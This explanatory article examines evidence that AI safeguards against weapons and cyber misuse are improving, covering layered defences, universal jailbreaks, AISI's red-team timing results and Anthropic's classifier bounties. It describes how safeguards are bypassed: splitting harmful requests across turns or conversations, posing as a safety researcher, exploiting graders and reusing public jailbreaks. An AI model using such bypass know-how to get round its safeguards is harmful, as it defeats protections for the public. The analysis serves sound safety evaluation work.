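# Are safeguards against harmful AI outputs improving? What trend evidence can and cannot establish

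## What safeguards are and how their strength is measured

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, forbid certain uses of them, especially help with biological or chemical weapons and with attacks on computer networks. A safeguard is a technical measure that enforces these rules. A developer can train the model to decline, run a second model that blocks dangerous exchanges, or close the accounts of people who repeatedly ask for forbidden help. Developers and outsiders test how well safeguards work by attacking them. A red team is a group of people or programs that does this with the owner's consent. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request its safeguards should block.

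Some safeguards are improving, according to the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of testing by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's red-team experts needed ten minutes to break one leading system and more than seven hours to break another released six months later. But AISI also reports that it has found a universal jailbreak, meaning a reusable one that works on most prohibited requests in a domain, for every system it has tested.

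The findings are compatible because a count of broken systems treats a system broken in ten minutes the same as one broken in seven hours. Judging how much protection the extra hours provide is harder, and requires first knowing what the experts were trying to bypass.

### One request through the layers

Suppose a user asks GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, to troubleshoot an experiment on a respiratory virus. OpenAI restricts this kind of help for users it has not vetted, because the same advice can be used in medical research or to make a weapon. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, describes the safeguards that enforce this restriction.

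The model's own refusal training comes first. OpenAI trained Sol on real and synthetic examples of dangerous biology requests so that it declines them. Such training generalises from examples, and it generalises imperfectly. When OpenAI scored the model's replies alone, without the monitors, Sol got 0.943 for safety on severe biology prompts, so about 6 in 100 drew an unsafe answer. (OpenAI took some of those prompts from red-teaming, so they are no sample of ordinary traffic.)

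Classifiers flag or block harmful exchanges. They are either separate models or detectors that read the main model's internal activity. A fast classifier first checks whether a message concerns biology, chemistry or hacking. If it does, a slower model that OpenAI calls a safety reasoner classifies the reply by threat type and blocks high-risk replies. For higher-risk uses, Sol also has detectors that monitor its internal activity as it writes. When the activity looks dangerous, the system pauses the reply, runs a separate check, and then either blocks the rest or lets it continue. The safety reasoner never checks a message that no first-stage classifier flags, so harmful exchanges missed at the first stage can get past it.

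A classifier's effectiveness also depends on which text it gets. An earlier Anthropic system used one classifier to check the question before there was an answer and another to check the answer without the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers getting past that system, partly because some answers look harmless to anyone who has not read the question. The paper's replacement checks the question and answer together.

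Even that classifier judges one exchange at a time. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such filters, distinguishes checks on single words, whole messages and entire sessions. Session checks can catch a harmful request spread over many innocent-looking turns. A user can also spread a request over several conversations, so OpenAI runs automated systems that look for patterns across them. This review tends to come late, because the user may already have some of the answers by the time a pattern appears.

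Account enforcement is the last layer. When an account passes a risk threshold, OpenAI can send it to deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer, who may restrict its access to biology or cyber help, or ban it. OpenAI calls this "a coarse tool". A business that builds an app on OpenAI's models may pass many people's messages through one account, and OpenAI can single out the offender only if the business attaches an optional identifier for each user. A ban also does little against someone who opens a new account. Because of this, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) pairs bans with identity checks in its example of a hypothetical developer's defences.

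Multiplying the miss rates of safeguard layers gives their combined miss rate only if the layers fail independently. OpenAI's monitors missed 5.2% of the biology examples in one test set, and Sol's refusal training missed 5.7% of the severe prompts in another. Multiplying these rates implies that about 3 requests in 1,000 get through both layers, but the rates come from different test sets. OpenAI tries to make the layers independent by training refusals separately from the classifiers. But an attacker, instead of drawing requests at random, keeps looking for one that gets past every layer at once.

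All of these safeguards also need maintenance. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* lists "maintenance safeguards" alongside those that protect the system and those that control who gets access to it. Clymer and colleagues imagine a developer that pays for reported jailbreaks, buys others on black markets when a novice could afford them, and retrains its defences every 24 hours. None of this is available for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. The user decides which classifiers run, can cheaply remove the refusal training, and never has to install a patch.

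### Single and universal jailbreaks

A single jailbreak gets one prohibited answer. People regularly post these answers on social media, and some embarrass the developer. But building a weapon or breaking into a well-defended network takes many steps, with follow-up questions whenever something goes wrong. Someone who had to find a new jailbreak for each question might well spend more time on jailbreaking than the model's help would save.

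A universal jailbreak removes that effort, so testers of severe misuse look almost only for these. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his AISI team's work, Davies compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe for consistently getting harmful and accurate information out of a model. Others can copy the recipe once someone has it.

Testers define a "universal" attack differently. Cunningham and colleagues define it as one that works on a majority of the target questions in a domain. Their own experiments used eight questions and reserved the strongest result for attacks that drew answers to all eight with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the Berkeley research non-profit FAR.AI, requires success on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Clymer and colleagues require answers equal to those of a model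 with no restrictions. An attack that worked on six of eight questions would be universal under the majority rule but would fall just short of FAR.AI's threshold.

### What the measures count

The most common measure is attack success rate, the share of attack attempts, or of harmful requests, that yield a prohibited answer under a stated grading rule. Wang and colleagues count an attempt as successful only if the filter allows the exchange and a judge rules that the reply serves the harmful goal. They separately measure the share of attempts that get past the filter, regardless of the judge's ruling. For a filter on inputs, this share can be much higher than the attack success rate, because the model may still refuse a request that the filter let through.

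The measured strength of a safeguard depends heavily on how replies are graded. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues told graders to compare each reply with a list of expected topics, to require a minimum number of them, and to consider whether the reply offered concrete steps. This measures coverage, but a reply can cover the right topics and still fail in a laboratory. The UK AI Security Institute warns that its own compliance scores do not capture whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it. Jailbreaks can also make the model less capable. When Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, it answered 74.2% correctly without an attack, and 32.3% and 49% under two different attacks.

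The rate also depends on which attempts are tested. The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) reports on a trial in which the London group Tech Against Terrorism put 627 requests to 134 models. Users who declared a terrorist purpose got a usable reply just under 2% of the time, compared with 16.9% for users who claimed to be safety researchers. A more inventive attacker would presumably get a different rate again, so neither figure can be treated as the overall success rate of attacks on these models.

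Expert time is the working time that a skilled red-teamer needs to find a universal jailbreak. It comes closer to what a defender wants to know, because the expert is free to adapt. Davies, whose team relies on it, calls it a "pretty rough metric". It depends on what the expert already knows, so the ten-minute result partly reflects a public attack that the team already had. Timing one expert also doesn't show how much experts vary. Clymer and colleagues propose plotting harmful requests fulfilled against time spent for each member of the red team, which is a better but more expensive design. Cunningham and colleagues mainly reported serious vulnerabilities per query submitted, because some of their systems had received far more attacks than others.

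FAR.AI measures effort by estimating how many dollars an attacker would spend to find one universal jailbreak with FAR.AI's automated toolkit. This is easier to repeat than measuring effort in expert working weeks, since the same program can run against every model. But it leaves out most of what a skilled person would add, and FAR.AI found that expertise multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold for some models. The estimate also covers only the cost of finding a jailbreak, and copying a finished one from a forum would cost far less.

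Computing time needs more careful interpretation. OpenAI reports using over 700,000 GPU hours, measured on Nvidia's A100 chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. That would take about 80 years on a single chip. The figure measures how much searching OpenAI did, but calculating the computing time per jailbreak would also require the number of jailbreaks found.

These effort measures all concern how hard a jailbreak is to find, which is one part of how bad it is. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes a scheme for rating cyber jailbreaks, drafted by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The scheme scores how easy a jailbreak is to discover from zero to three. It separately scores how easy the jailbreak is to deploy, the range of tasks it opens up, and how much it adds to what attackers can already do with other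 tools. The forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scheme before then.

Classifier recall is the share of harmful examples in a test set that the classifier catches. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6's monitors caught 94.8% of biology examples and 80.6% of cybersecurity examples, using examples that it chose to be difficult. Recall doesn't account for attackers searching for new examples. It also doesn't count harmless requests blocked by mistake, so a classifier that flagged everything would score 100%.

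Over-refusal is the blocking or declining of legitimate requests, and its measured rate depends heavily on which requests are counted. OpenAI tested Sol's own refusals on benign prompts about advanced biology, and Sol handled 98.9% of them without over-refusing. Cunningham and colleagues instead report flags as a share of all production traffic, which was 0.05% for their final system. That share includes correct flags, and it is low partly because most people who talk to a chatbot never ask about pathogens, so a virologist could still be blocked every day. A sensible comparison of security holds over-refusal fixed. Cunningham and colleagues did this for two of their systems, setting both to refuse 0.1% of the exchanges in WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, before counting vulnerabilities.

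### Five things "improving" can mean

When somebody claims that safeguards are improving, the claim could be any of these:

1. Fewer successes for a fixed attack. A tester runs the same list of jailbreaks against an old system and a new one. This is cheap and repeatable. It is also easy to ace, since a developer who patches everything on the list gets a perfect score whatever the next attack would do.
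2. More effort for an adaptive attacker, one who revises the attack in response to the defence. The ten minutes and seven hours belong here.
3. Wider coverage of harms. Davies describes a model that took his team around five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and around ten minutes for other harmful requests. Developers build some classifiers for a single subject, and a subject with few innocent uses is easier to wall off.
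4. More developers protected. FAR.AI argues that an attacker whom one model refuses will probably try several others, so that security depends heavily on the weakest model within reach. In the Tech Against Terrorism trial, 132 of the 134 models gave information useful for an attack. A single company could make its own safeguards ten times harder to beat and hardly move that count.
5. Less harm in the world. This is what the other four are for, and no red team can observe it directly. Clymer and colleagues would estimate it as the difference between the risk with the safeguarded model available and the risk if the model did not exist, which requires guesses about how long would-be attackers are willing to persist.

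Most of the published numbers concern the first two, probably because a tester can produce them with one model and a few weeks.

### Who tests, and what they can see

Developers have the most access by far. They can switch safeguard layers on and off, read the model's internal activity, and retrain whatever fails. They also decide what to publish about their own product. The UK AI Security Institute recommends that third parties either gather the evidence or assess what the developer has gathered.

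Four private red-teaming organisations, working as contractors, tested GPT-5.6 for more than a month. OpenAI gave them grey-box access, which means they could see some inner workings that ordinary users cannot. In this case, they saw the safety reasoner's written reasoning and the classifiers' verdicts in real time. Many of these testers have worked with OpenAI over several launches and carry their techniques from one to the next. This makes them better at finding holes, so the testers' skill changes between releases along with the model.

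Government institutes can get similar access by agreement. For GPT-5.6, AISI saw the safety reasoner's reasoning, the classifier verdicts and the exact wording of the policy the system enforces. Without that help, an outsider would presumably need longer to find the same weakness. Bans also slow the search. A red team that keeps losing its accounts gets little done, so Clymer and colleagues suggest leaving the accounts open, telling testers when they would have been banned, and adding the time they would have lost to their score.

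Non-profits such as FAR.AI choose their own targets and can rank developers by name, which AISI avoids doing in its trends report. Public competitions, like the one AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan AI, bring in many more attackers, who typically see only the model's replies. Developers' bounty programmes also pay outsiders to look for jailbreaks, and the result can depend on who takes part. For one of Anthropic's systems, no bounty participant found a jailbreak that got detailed enough answers to all eight target questions, but expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks with substantial effort and automated tools.

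## Two UK tests six months apart: from 10 minutes to seven hours

The ten-minute and seven-hour results come from one chart in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in December 2025. The chart compares two anonymised systems, Model A and Model B, released six months apart during 2024 and 2025. In each test, an expert posing as an attacker looked for a universal jailbreak for biological misuse, one of the subjects that developers defend most heavily. The expert jailbroke Model A in ten minutes using a weakness that was already public. Model B took seven hours and required a new attack. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer to develop a similar one.

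Once found, the attacks had a 98% success rate against Model A and 89% against Model B, according to the PDF edition. The UK AI Security Institute treats these rates as similar, but the attacks failed more than five times as often against Model B (11%) as against Model A (2%). If each request succeeded or failed independently, someone who needed ten answers would get all ten on the first try about 82% of the time from Model A and 31% from Model B. A real attacker could presumably rephrase and try again, so the practical gap is smaller. Still, the time needed to find an attack doesn't capture all of Model B's extra protection.

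### What counted as success

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes success in two slightly different ways. In the body of the chapter, it reports that its universal jailbreaks extract forbidden information about as accurately as a similarly capable model with no safeguards would provide it. This standard is demanding because it excludes attacks that get a model to answer but make its answers too muddled to be useful.

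The caption under the two-system chart uses a lower standard, a "high rate of model compliance" with harmful requests that the developer trained the model not to answer. AISI also warns there that compliance may not indicate risk. AISI may well have checked the answers' accuracy separately, but it publishes no accuracy figures for either system, so outsiders can't tell how good Model B's answers were after seven hours of work.

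AISI does have ways to measure this. Elsewhere in the same report, it scores laboratory protocols written by models on a ten-point scale, where a score below five means that at least one essential component is missing. A model could therefore comply fully with a harmful request and still write a protocol that scores three. AISI also had people without a scientific background write protocols for a virology task. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one, compared with those who had only the internet. A study like that with a jailbroken Model B would take far longer than seven hours, but AISI would learn much more about risk from it than from a compliance rate.

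### Reusing an attack and inventing one

AISI's expert took 10 minutes to break Model A by using a weakness that someone else had already discovered. The seven hours include the time spent on discovery, but the 10 minutes do not. If Model A's weakness had never become public, AISI would probably have needed longer to break it, and the gap would be smaller.

It seems fair to count a public attack against Model A, because real attackers try public attacks first, and a developer that leaves one working has a weak safeguard no matter who found it. But this means the gap between the two results combines two kinds of progress, closing publicly known holes and making new ones harder to find. A developer can close a known hole only once, so that part of the gain can't recur at every release. And if somebody posted the Model B attack and the developer failed to patch it, the next attacker would also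 need only minutes.

Other differences between the tests could have raised or lowered the ratio. Davies said his team has come up with more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders have made progress. The people who attacked Model B were therefore probably better equipped than those who attacked Model A. If so, the seven hours understate how much harder the later system was to break.

Access matters as well. When AISI began testing OpenAI's biological safeguards, OpenAI provided non-public prototypes of them, versions of its models with certain guardrails removed, and internal policy guidance. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the institute evaluating several iterations of the company's defences. Help like this ought to shorten the search for a way past the safeguards. AISI doesn't state what access its expert had to Model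 A or Model B.

### From "two leading systems" to "model generations"

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) words its findings fairly carefully. Its summary reports a "40x difference in expert effort" between two models. Its blog post *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, published with the report, says expert time rose only for certain models and categories of request.

The UK government's press release of 18 December 2025, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, states the same result more broadly. It says that the time to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours "between model generations", "a roughly 40-fold improvement". It omits that the result covered only biological misuse and only two systems. "Generations" also suggests that a company's new model replaced its old one, but AISI never wrote that Model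 B replaced Model A.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) doesn't name either system in the web version, the PDF or the blog post, and Davies didn't name them in his talk. AISI explains in an appendix that it wants to show broad trends, not to compare models or companies. It also doesn't say whether the two systems share a developer. AISI introduces the chart by crediting recent progress partly to OpenAI's Deliberative Alignment training method and Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, and Davies gave ChatGPT Agent, GPT-5 and Anthropic's classifiers as examples of his team's work. These may be hints, but they are examples of progress in general and don't identify A or B.

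The developer's identity matters because safeguards differ so much between developers at any one time. In the next chart, AISI compares two recent models from different providers and finds a tenfold difference in expert time on the same subject. If A and B also came from different companies, a gap of that size could account for much of the 40-fold difference, even if neither company had improved its safeguards. If one company made both, the result is much better evidence that its safeguards got stronger. AISI labels the providers in the next chart "Provider 1" and "Provider 2", but gives no such labels for A and B.

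Retellings have blurred the result further. The summary that FAR.AI published with Davies's talk says "some models improved" from ten minutes to seven hours, which makes it sound as if individual models had been strengthened over six months. UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025) followed the UK government's press release closely. The press release warns that the findings come from controlled tests and don't assess real-world risk. The government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), published the same day, doesn't mention the 40-fold figure.

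### How much two times can show

AISI gives one time for each system and no margin of error. We can estimate a rough margin if we make an assumption about how such searches go. The calculation below is an illustration and is not AISI's.

Suppose that an expert attacking a given system has the same chance of success in every minute, however long the search has already lasted. The time to the first success then follows an exponential distribution. The observed times are 10 minutes and 420 minutes, taking "over seven hours" as exactly seven, and their ratio is 42. The ratio we want is between the average times that a great many equally skilled experts would take on each system.

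Single exponential times vary enormously. For two equally strong systems, the chance that the second takes more than *k* times as long as the first is 1/(1 + *k*). To see why, imagine each search as an alarm clock that may ring at any minute, and stretch the first clock's time by a factor of *k*. It now rings at 1/*k* of the other clock's rate. When two such clocks race, the chance that a particular one rings first is its share of their combined rate:

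(1/*k*) / (1 + 1/*k*) = 1/(1 + *k*)

With *k* = 39, this chance is 1 in 40, or 2.5%. The chance that the first system takes more than 39 times as long as the second is also 2.5%. If the systems differ in strength, the observed ratio scales with the true one. So in 95% of such experiments, the observed ratio is within a factor of 39 of the true ratio. Dividing and multiplying the observed ratio of 42 by 39 gives a 95% interval from about 1.1 to about 1,640.

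On this assumption, the interval barely excludes 1, so the result favours Model B being harder to break. It barely constrains how much harder, because the data fit Model B taking 8% longer to break on average about as well as they fit it taking well over a thousand times longer.

More experts would narrow this interval quickly. With *n* independent experts on each system, the factor comes from the F distribution (a standard distribution for ratios) with 2*n* and 2*n* degrees of freedom. The table shows the interval if the ratio of average times were still 42.

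| Independent experts per system | Factor | 95% interval for the true ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | 1.1 to 1,640 |
| 2 | 9.6 | 4.4 to 403 |
| 5 | 3.7 | 11 to 156 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 17 to 103 |

Five experts per system would be enough to say with reasonable confidence that Model B was at least ten times harder.

This kind of test is hard to repeat, though. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) generally runs each evaluation task ten times per model unless a caption states otherwise. But an expert who has broken a system already knows how to break it, so a real repeat needs someone new who hasn't heard about the attack. Colleagues on one team are also poor substitutes for independent attackers. If five AISI researchers all knew the same public attack, each might break Model A in ten minutes, but their similar times would be little guide to how long attackers elsewhere would take.

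The assumption of a constant chance per minute is probably wrong too. Experts presumably try known attacks first, so the chance of success is high at the start and drops once those have failed. That would make times vary more than the exponential distribution implies, and the interval should be wider. But developing a new attack may take several stages of work, which would make times vary less. If every search consisted of two exponential stages of equal average length, one expert per system would be as informative as two are in the table.

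AISI presents A and B as an example of progress, and it evidently chose them after seeing the results. Testing them with more experts would give a more precise ratio between the two models, but it wouldn't show whether a typical pair of releases improved. To show that, AISI would have to publish times for many systems, including those that got no harder to break. AISI acknowledges that progress "can seem rapid or very muted" depending on which systems and types of misuse one measures.

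### Where safeguards were weaker

Progress can look modest in comparisons by provider, subject and access. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) timed how long its experts took to find what it calls a strong universal jailbreak, this time using the more demanding standard, which requires answers nearly as accurate as those of an unprotected model. Most of the times are from AISI's chart, and Davies gives the five-hour figure for the stronger provider.

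| What differed | Weaker case | Stronger case | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider (both biological misuse) | 30 minutes | about 5 hours | 10 |
| Subject (same model) | 10 minutes, other misuse | about 5 hours, biological misuse | 30 |
| Access | 20 minutes, open-weight | about 5 hours, closed | 15 |

Each row again has one time per case, so the factor of 39 applies here too. All three intervals include 1, so under the exponential assumption no pair would establish a difference by itself. The case for unevenness is still strong because it has other support. A short time is expected for an open-weight model because its user controls the safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also reports that, across its testing in general, it has often found jailbreaks much more easily outside biological misuse. The charted pairs are best read as illustrations of what AISI's testers have seen many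 times and published only in part.

Time measurements miss some of the unevenness in safeguards. Even within a single category such as biological misuse, AISI found malicious requests that models answered without a jailbreak. Some developers of closed models also let customers train a model further on their own examples, or offer an interface that lacks certain safeguards, and AISI warns that both can create weaknesses that are difficult to fix. A result from the best-protected interface may not apply to the others.

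The spread between providers is still evidence of change when compared with earlier results. In May 2024 AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, tested several anonymous models and reported, as Cybersecurity Dive quoted it, that all of them "remain highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks". By late 2025 it found that only some recent systems fell to basic, widely available attacks, while others took specialists many hours to jailbreak. The models and tests differed, so the comparison doesn't measure a rate of improvement. But it suggests that the best-defended systems have become harder to jailbreak than the rest, and it doesn't depend only on the 10-minute and seven-hour results.

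### Effort as the explanation

AISI's explanation is that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on the effort and resources that go into developing, testing and deploying them. In AISI's data from a public competition, there was little connection between a model's capability and its resistance to attack. Davies recalled that when he started, people thought smarter models might understand a situation well enough to stop giving harmful help, but he hasn't seen evidence that this is the main driver.

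The comparison within a single model is probably the best evidence for this explanation. The model's general capability was the same whether AISI asked about biology or something else, so it doesn't account for the thirtyfold difference in times. Classifiers built only for biology can explain that difference. Biology's fewer innocent uses may also explain part of it, and that part would remain even if developers spread their effort evenly.

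The timing also fits this explanation. AISI observed the gains after several companies had added layers of safeguards and put more work into finding and quickly fixing universal jailbreaks. AISI plots robustness against capability, but it has published no budgets, staff numbers or testing hours that would let anyone plot robustness against effort. The explanation is therefore an informed judgement, which deserves some weight because AISI's testers have worked inside these companies' safeguard programmes.

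If AISI is right, a company that neglects its safeguards can't expect its next, smarter model to make up for it. Companies also choose which of their systems get the most advanced defences, so a developer could sell a less protected model alongside a very well-protected flagship. If a developer cut its spending on safeguards, the times might go down.

### What "every system we tested" covers

AISI also says it has found universal jailbreaks for "every single system" it has tested, though the wording again varies. In its executive summary, AISI makes the weaker claim that it found "vulnerabilities" in every system. According to the UK government's press release, every system "remains vulnerable to some form of bypass", which is weaker about the kind of attack but stronger about the present. AISI reports attacks to developers and helps fix them, so a jailbreak it found in testing may no longer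 work. Given the record, a new attack would probably work on the repaired system, but that is a prediction.

The claim covers testing from November 2023, when AISI began its evaluations, until the report came out in December 2025. The report focuses on models released between 2022 and October 2025. AISI had studied more than 30 systems by then, but it used different methods on different systems and doesn't state how many went through a safeguards test. "Every" could therefore refer to considerably fewer than 30 systems.

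The attackers were specialists with unusual advantages. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has experts in attacking machine-learning systems on its team, and its *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary collaboration. AISI sometimes tests a model before its release, or with safeguards that differ from those on the public version. A perfect record for such a team shows that a determined expert can get past the safeguards, but not that an ordinary user could have done the same to the public version.

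For this claim, a universal jailbreak only has to work on one model. AISI doesn't break the claim down by subject, so a system could count as broken because of its weakest area even if its biological safeguards held up much better. AISI also doesn't say how long a system would have to resist attack to count as having survived. Without that limit, the record mostly shows that AISI's experts have so far kept going until they succeeded, and it would look the same whether a system took them ten minutes or ten weeks.

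At least one retelling merges this record with a different experiment. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* says AISI evaluated 22 anonymous models in 1.8 million attempts and identified more than 62,000 harmful behaviours. Those numbers come from the public competition with Gray Swan AI, whose many outside participants worked under different conditions from AISI's own experts. In *Our 2025 year in review*, AISI's director, Beaumont (2025), attributes the 62,000 vulnerabilities to the work with Gray Swan, and separately reports that testing biological safeguards with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks.

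In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against "the best defended systems", according to its *Updates on AISI's work*. Automation makes expert time harder to use as a measure. If an expert spends weeks building a tool and then breaks the next system overnight, very little of that working time was spent on the system itself, so the result wouldn't be comparable with Model B's seven hours.

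AISI then needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for malicious cyber requests to GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that a universal jailbreak also got cyberattack help from GPT-5.6 Sol. The six-hour and seven-hour results cover different subjects, so comparing them can't show that progress has stalled. But the six-hour result is a reason not to read the "+40x over 6 months" on AISI's chart as a continuing rate. Another 40-fold increase after Model B would have meant about 280 hours, or seven working weeks, for the next system.

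Davies expects a contest in which attacks and defences both become more complex. He called the change from ten minutes to seven hours real progress and said he would have been very happy to hear of it six months earlier, but he thinks the field is "a long way from cracking it" against dedicated adversaries. He also said his team was working on better measures than time. AISI planned to publish regular editions of the Trends Report, and a second edition might add a third system to the biology chart, but AISI's list of posts through late October 2026 doesn't include one.

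## Anthropic's classifiers: one kind of safeguard tested over successive versions

The versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are closer to a controlled series than Model A and Model B are, because they are known to come from one developer. Since January 2025, Anthropic has published tests of several versions, most of them aimed at stopping help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

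### From written rules to a working filter

The "constitution" lists, in ordinary English, what the model may and may not help with. In Anthropic's example, it allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. The permitted items matter because a classifier trained only on forbidden chemistry might learn to block chemistry in general.

Sharma and colleagues, who introduced the method, used the list to generate training data. A model with no refusal training wrote questions in every category and answered them, and another model removed any refusals. The team then made more examples by translating, rephrasing and rewriting these in the style of known jailbreaks, and had a language model invent further attacks. They also added harmless material from contractors to reduce false alarms. Covering a new danger requires editing the list and running the process again.

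The first version checked questions and answers separately. After each token (a word or part of a word) Claude wrote, the answer classifier estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful. If the estimate passed a threshold, the system stopped the answer there.

Stopping is irreversible, so the researchers trained this classifier on its highest estimate so far:

p(t) = max(σ(z₁), …, σ(z_t))

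Here z_t is the classifier's raw score after token t, and σ converts a score into a probability between 0 and 1. A single high score early in a harmless answer therefore counts as an error for the whole answer, just as it would cut off the answer for a user. Training on the maximum alone can be unstable, because only one token in each answer then provides a training signal. Sharma and colleagues started by training on each token's own estimate and gradually shifted to the maximum.

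### The bounty and the public challenge

For the first human test, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype that protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that answered ten weapons questions. About 183 people actively took part. Sharma and colleagues estimate that they spent 4,720 hours on the attacks, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The "over 3,000 hours" in the paper's introduction is close to the low end of that range. None of the 113 reports contained a jailbreak that answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model. One appeared to, but the team found that a software fault had kept sending text after the classifier triggered.

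The prototype would also have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website, so nobody could have sold it.

Willison (2025), a software developer, was disappointed that Anthropic asked for a single universal jailbreak, since one that worked on only some of the questions would also have revealed a gap. The paper does report such partial successes. Nine reports contained answers to more than six questions when graders required half the detail an unprotected model gives, and Anthropic paid out $95,000 in all. When graders required full detail, no report contained answers to more than five. Sharma and colleagues think the most successful testers mostly exploited the grading, for instance with very long answers that gained points through length. But testers earned their reward at half the detail, so they had little reason to try for more.

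A separate comparison shows how much of the protection came from the classifiers. The researchers took a random tenth of the bounty prompts and ran them against different combinations of safeguards. About 16% succeeded against a model with no safeguards, 14% against one with ordinary refusal training, 2% once they added the input classifier, and 0.5% with both classifiers. (The first figure is low because many testers had reworded their questions so heavily that even a fully willing model gave little harmful detail.)

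Sharma and colleagues then built a version that covered chemical weapons and needed less computing power, and tested it only with automatically generated attacks. Of 10,000 such prompts, 86% succeeded against Claude without classifiers and 4.4% with them. Refusals on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which could be chance in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Running the classifiers increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%.

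In February 2025, Anthropic opened a demonstration of its classifiers to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. It counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. The participant count probably leaves out people who did not pass the first question, since 339 is also the number who passed it. Four participants passed all eight questions, all in the last two days. One used a universal jailbreak and another used a borderline one. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that the other two combined several separate jailbreaks. The four shared $55,000.

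The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker could learn only by trying the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered them and retrained the classifiers against any jailbreaks those users found.

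The difference between the first round's apparent success and the second's apparent failure could be due to chance. Even if the bounty testers had found universal jailbreaks at the public challenge's rate of one per 3,700 hours, they would have had about a 28% chance of finding none in 4,720 hours.

### Four more versions

Cunningham and colleagues later compared four versions in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The first still checked the question and the answer separately. The second checked them together, which took 50% more compute because a larger model processed the answers. In the third, a small classifier screened everything and passed about 10% of traffic to a larger one.

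The fourth version replaced the small classifier with a linear probe. A probe takes the numbers that Claude computes internally for each token, multiplies each by a learned weight and adds up the results. Claude computes those numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. During training, the researchers averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word wouldn't get a whole answer flagged. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier, and the system combined their scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45. The probe and classifier together do better than either alone, apparently because they make different mistakes. Their scores on jailbreak attempts agreed less than those of two ordinary classifiers did.

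The table covers all these rounds and adds the bounty for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026 with much broader classifiers. The classifiers differ from each row to the next. An asterisk marks any other condition known to differ from the row above, and a dash means Anthropic gave no figure. "Half detail" means half the detail of an unprotected model's answer. From the fourth row on, the amount of computing is shown on a scale where the version with separate checks is 100.

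| Version and protected model | Testers | Hours | Attempts | Top reward | Definition of success | Successes | Refusals | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 183, invited | 4,720 | 113 reports | $15,000 | All 10 weapons questions, half detail | 0 | 44% of traffic | — |
| Cheaper version, newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet* | Program* | — | 10,000 prompts* | None* | Harmful answer on chemical weapons* | 4.4% of prompts | 0.38 points added | 23.7% added |
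| Public challenge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 339, open to all* | 3,700 | 300,000 chats* | $20,000* | All 8 chemical questions, one jailbreak* | 1 | — | — |
| Separate checks, Claude Sonnet 3.7* | Bounty* | — | 695,000 queries* | At least $25,000* | At least 6 of 8 weapons questions, half detail* | 13 (4 answered all 8) | 0.073% of traffic | 100 |
| Joint check, Claude Opus 4* | Bounty | — | 226,000 queries | At least $25,000 | As above | 2 (1 answered all 8) | 0.038% of traffic | 150 |
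| Two stages, Claude Opus 4 | Bounty | — | 569,000 queries | $35,000* | As above, 4 questions new* | 5 (none answered all 8) | 0.036% of traffic | 27.8 |
| Probe first, Claude Sonnet 4.5* | Bounty | 1,736 | 198,000 queries | $35,000 | As above | 1 (did not answer all 8) | 0.050% of traffic* | 3.5 |
| Claude Fable 5* | Bounty | Over 1,000 | — | — | Broad bypass of cyber safeguards* | 0 | Under 5% of sessions* | — |

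### What the series shows

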